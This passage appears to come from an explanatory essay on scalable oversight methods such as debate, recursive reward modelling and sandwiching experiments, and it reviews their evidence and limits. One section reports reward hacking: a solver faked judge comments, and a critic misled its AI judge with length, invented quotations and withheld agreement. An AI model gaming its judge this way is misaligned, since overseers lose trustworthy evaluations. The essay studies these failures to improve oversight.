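People don't judge holidays or medical advice as reliably as a computer checks sums, so debate also depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show where this is true. They worry that judges may believe whatever they want to hear, or may not understand the final point of disagreement.

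The honest debater also needs to know where the lie is, which in the prime-counting example means knowing the correct count for each half. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original theory could require an honest debater to carry out an exponential number of steps. They designed versions in which the honest debater needs only a manageable number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent that can carry out far more.

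The 2018 paper tested debate only on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When two opponents took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge sided with the honest opponent 88.9% of the time, but it only had to choose between those two digits. When it could choose any of the ten digits, it was right 74.4% of the time, which is a fairer comparison with the random-pixel result.

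### Help built from helped judgments

Labelling projects often train a model on labels it helped people make, as Meta did with SAM. But Meta's task stayed the same in every round, and people could always do it without help. In recursive reward modelling, the task gets harder at each level, and people increasingly rely on reports they can't practically check.

OpenAI built a system of this kind to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, describe how it worked:

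1. A program cut each book into passages.
2. People wrote summaries of passages and compared pairs of summaries by the model, and the team trained the model on both.
3. The model's summaries of 10 to 13 neighbouring passages became the text for the next level. People wrote and compared summaries of that text without reading the passages.
4. The process continued upwards until one summary covered the whole book.

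Judging a whole-book summary from the book itself would have cost more than 50 times as much. To test the finished system, Wu and colleagues paid two people to read each of 40 popular new books, write their own summary and rate the model's. The best model scored 6 out of 7 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 on just over 15%. On average, its summaries were still much worse than people's.

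Mistakes built up across levels, and whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand for a dance, but the model described it as a marriage proposal. People at the next level judged a summary only against the text in front of them, so they would have marked the proposal as accurate.

Omissions add up in the same way. If a fact has a 90% chance of surviving each round of summarising, it has a 66% chance of surviving four rounds.

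People could use a model's summaries to judge a longer one, but the experiment doesn't show that training on the higher levels improves the model. A model trained only on the opening passages of each book and one summary of them did about as well as a model trained on every level.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested more levels directly. Their 32 participants, most of them experienced full-time annotators, answered hard multiple-choice questions in mathematics and English. At the first level, they saw two AI answers. At the second, they also saw two AI critiques of those answers, and at the third, two critiques of the critiques. Here is how often people chose the right answer:

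| Task and AI model | No help | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Most of the gain came from seeing the AI's answers at all. Averaged over the four rows, accuracy rose from 39% to 62% at the first level, then to 64% at both deeper levels. The AI's own first answers were right 57% of the time, so people improved on them. But with 64 questions per task, a few questions could explain the changes between levels. The researchers had also removed questions that a model always or never got right, so people might improve less on the AI's answers with an ordinary mix of questions.

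Wen and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because of a separate experiment in which people critiqued other people's work. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for a first answer to 94% at the third level. Much of this gain came from using more people's work, since a majority vote of first-level critiques reached 88% for similar effort. The extra levels therefore added about three or four correct answers out of 64.

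Neither experiment shows what happens without any human involvement. *RecurSE* (2026) describes a model, trained without human labels, that grades answers while a copy of it grades the grading. The scores it gives itself eventually stop being informative, and its performance on unfamiliar material declines. The method needs a small set of human-checked labels to show when training should stop.

### Judging without gold labels

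Labelling teams handle items that have no settled answer by taking a majority vote, asking a senior expert or accepting that several labels are reasonable. None of these methods helps when an answer is definitely right or wrong but nobody involved can tell which.

Researchers study this situation by creating an artificial version of it. In a "sandwiching" experiment, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, the model's knowledge falls between that of the participants and that of experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model, and the experts score the results only at the end.

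The first such test, by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used published answer keys instead of experts. Participants could chat with an AI assistant from Anthropic as they answered exam questions from MMLU, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to read:

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
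|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model, with the best method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimates for experts or unhurried readers | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model clearly did better than either the model alone or people alone. But each result comes from four people and about 100 questions, and the researchers excluded the best participant from each group of five because that person did better alone than the model. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible if nobody knew it.

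In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and suggested a less impressive explanation for the exam results. People may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Longer conversations with the model were associated with fewer correct answers.

A simple calculation shows how well this can work. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, for a score of 55%. If the model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer, copying its answers to the rest raises the person's score to 76%. These invented numbers come close to the real results, even though the person never has to spot a mistake by the model. If the person knows only 5% of the answers, the same strategy scores 62%, only two points above the model alone.

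Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people and questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Most participants knew little about these subjects and scored 55% alone, where guessing would give 50%. After chatting with a model that was right on 75% of the questions, they scored 71%, which is lower than if they had copied its answer every time. In a second study, people who checked a model's answers online became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones.

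This is stronger evidence about hard tasks than the earlier experiment, because participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. Some participants still caught errors. In 72 conversations, the participant was right even though the model had been wrong when the researchers asked it beforehand. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer this time, but in 40, the participant found a contradiction or put together the answer from several replies.

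Partial knowledge offers another way to measure accuracy. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses labels that say what an answer is not. For example, a heart specialist may not know what disease a patient has but may be able to rule out heart failure. In the simplest case, each question has *K* possible answers and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones at random. If *h* is how often the model's answer is the one ruled out, then:

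estimated accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *h*

If each question has five possible answers, and 5% of the time a model picks the one an expert ruled out, its estimated accuracy is 80%. Asking experts to rule out wrong answers extends labelling practice to questions that no single expert can answer. The method still requires an expert who can reliably rule out a wrong answer for each question. The estimate also assumes that experts choose at random which wrong answer to rule out, and real experts won't.

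### Models that gain from misleading the judge

The program that suggested word classes for the Penn Treebank did not benefit when an annotator overlooked its mistakes. Document review in lawsuits is a closer precedent, because the side doing the search may benefit from missing damaging documents. But training repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever its judge rewards, while a law firm doesn't adjust its search thousands of times to find out what the other side overlooks.

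*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this from Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model judging its answers. They had an answer key but used it only to measure progress.

With the judge alone, the solver's scores kept rising while its real accuracy eventually fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text imitating another participant, such as a fake comment from the judge. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

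The team then added a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed about as accurate as before, and the solver kept its gains for much longer. The solver's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the team trained it directly on the answer key. Avoiding the later decline is more useful than this small gain, since a team without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

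The critic learned to mislead the judge too. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Under some versions of its instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because agreeing earned less reward. With a weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

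This is good evidence that an opponent can make a judge harder to exploit. However, the judge was an AI model and the answers were short and definite. People might fall for different tricks, and a persuasive but wrong argument may be harder to expose on a policy question than in a calculation.

### Opposing arguments as a check

When two annotators disagree, many labelling projects ask a third person to decide. The system in *Double Triangle Annotation* is closer to debate because it shows people two conflicting AI outputs, but neither output responds to the other, and nobody trains the models to win. The same was true of the debate display in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, and that display did not help raters.

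Recchia and colleagues found a more mixed result. Half of their participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did significantly better when the model's own answer was wrong, which is when a check matters most, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

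The newest experiment used real exchanges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. They had to choose between two statements, one true and one false, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Another group questioned a single AI adviser, which the researchers assigned to argue for either the true or the false statement:

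| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with judges' answers combined by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, and the single-adviser group did not improve. But guessing would score 50%, so 57.6% is a poor result for anyone who needs reliable judgments. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages suggest about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the other. With groups of that size, chance could easily explain the difference between their final scores.

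Judges' confidence was somewhat useful. In the combined debate and group-discussion data, people who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. If a team used that threshold for confidence routing, one in four of the judgments it accepted would still be wrong.

People did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where judges with strong prior beliefs assessed claims about Covid-19. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy after debates, while AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. However, Carro and colleagues found that debate helped some AI judges and made others less accurate, which is a reason for caution about replacing human judges with AI.

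Older results also conflict. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which debate didn't help people answer questions about a story, and a 2023 one in which it did. In the later experiment, the judges couldn't read the story, but they could ask questions and decide when the debate ended. A debater who can reveal part of a hidden text gives the judge new information. Carro and colleagues note that debate doesn't consistently beat asking the judge directly when both sides have the same information.

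Most of these experiments test only half of the 2018 proposal. Researchers told one debater to defend a false answer, then measured whether the judge noticed. Irving and colleagues wanted both models to choose their own answers, even the same one, and hoped training would teach them that honesty wins. Kenton and colleagues come closer to this design because their solver could give any answer, but their critic always got a higher reward for attacking it.

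### New methods or new names?

A sceptic could argue that AI-assisted evaluation is mostly annotation tooling under a new name. Several papers support parts of this argument, although they were written for other purposes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that everyday oversight of an AI system often consists of one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. This is very close to pre-labelling. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) presents debate as a way to label training data with rewards. Bowman and colleagues hired their participants through Surge AI, a data-labelling company.

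Wu and colleagues also credit earlier work that used models trained on simple tasks to help people label data for harder ones. They cite a 2020 project in which models searched for evidence so that people could check facts faster and more accurately.

The opposing argument is that the proposals were always meant for tasks where ordinary checking fails. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that unaided people could not train models on such tasks with reward modelling. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the point more strongly, stating that people struggle "by definition" to evaluate the tasks that require these methods. On this view, the similarity between debate and pre-labelling is superficial.

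The sceptic is largely right about the tools people have used so far. CriticGPT suggested comments for people to keep or delete, and Google DeepMind's study sent uncertain items to human raters. But the argument is weaker for training two models against each other, or for training each helper on judgments that an earlier helper made possible. Both methods change what the models learn, as well as how quickly a person can label an item.

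Nobody has shown recursive reward modelling or debate working on the tasks that are supposed to make them necessary. Wu and colleagues paid people to read the books, and Kenton and colleagues had an answer key. Experiments like these can show that a method fails, or that it works on questions somebody can answer. Extending a success to harder questions assumes that the method keeps working as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight that gives a reason to doubt this. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and model, but all four succeeded less often as the model being overseen grew stronger.
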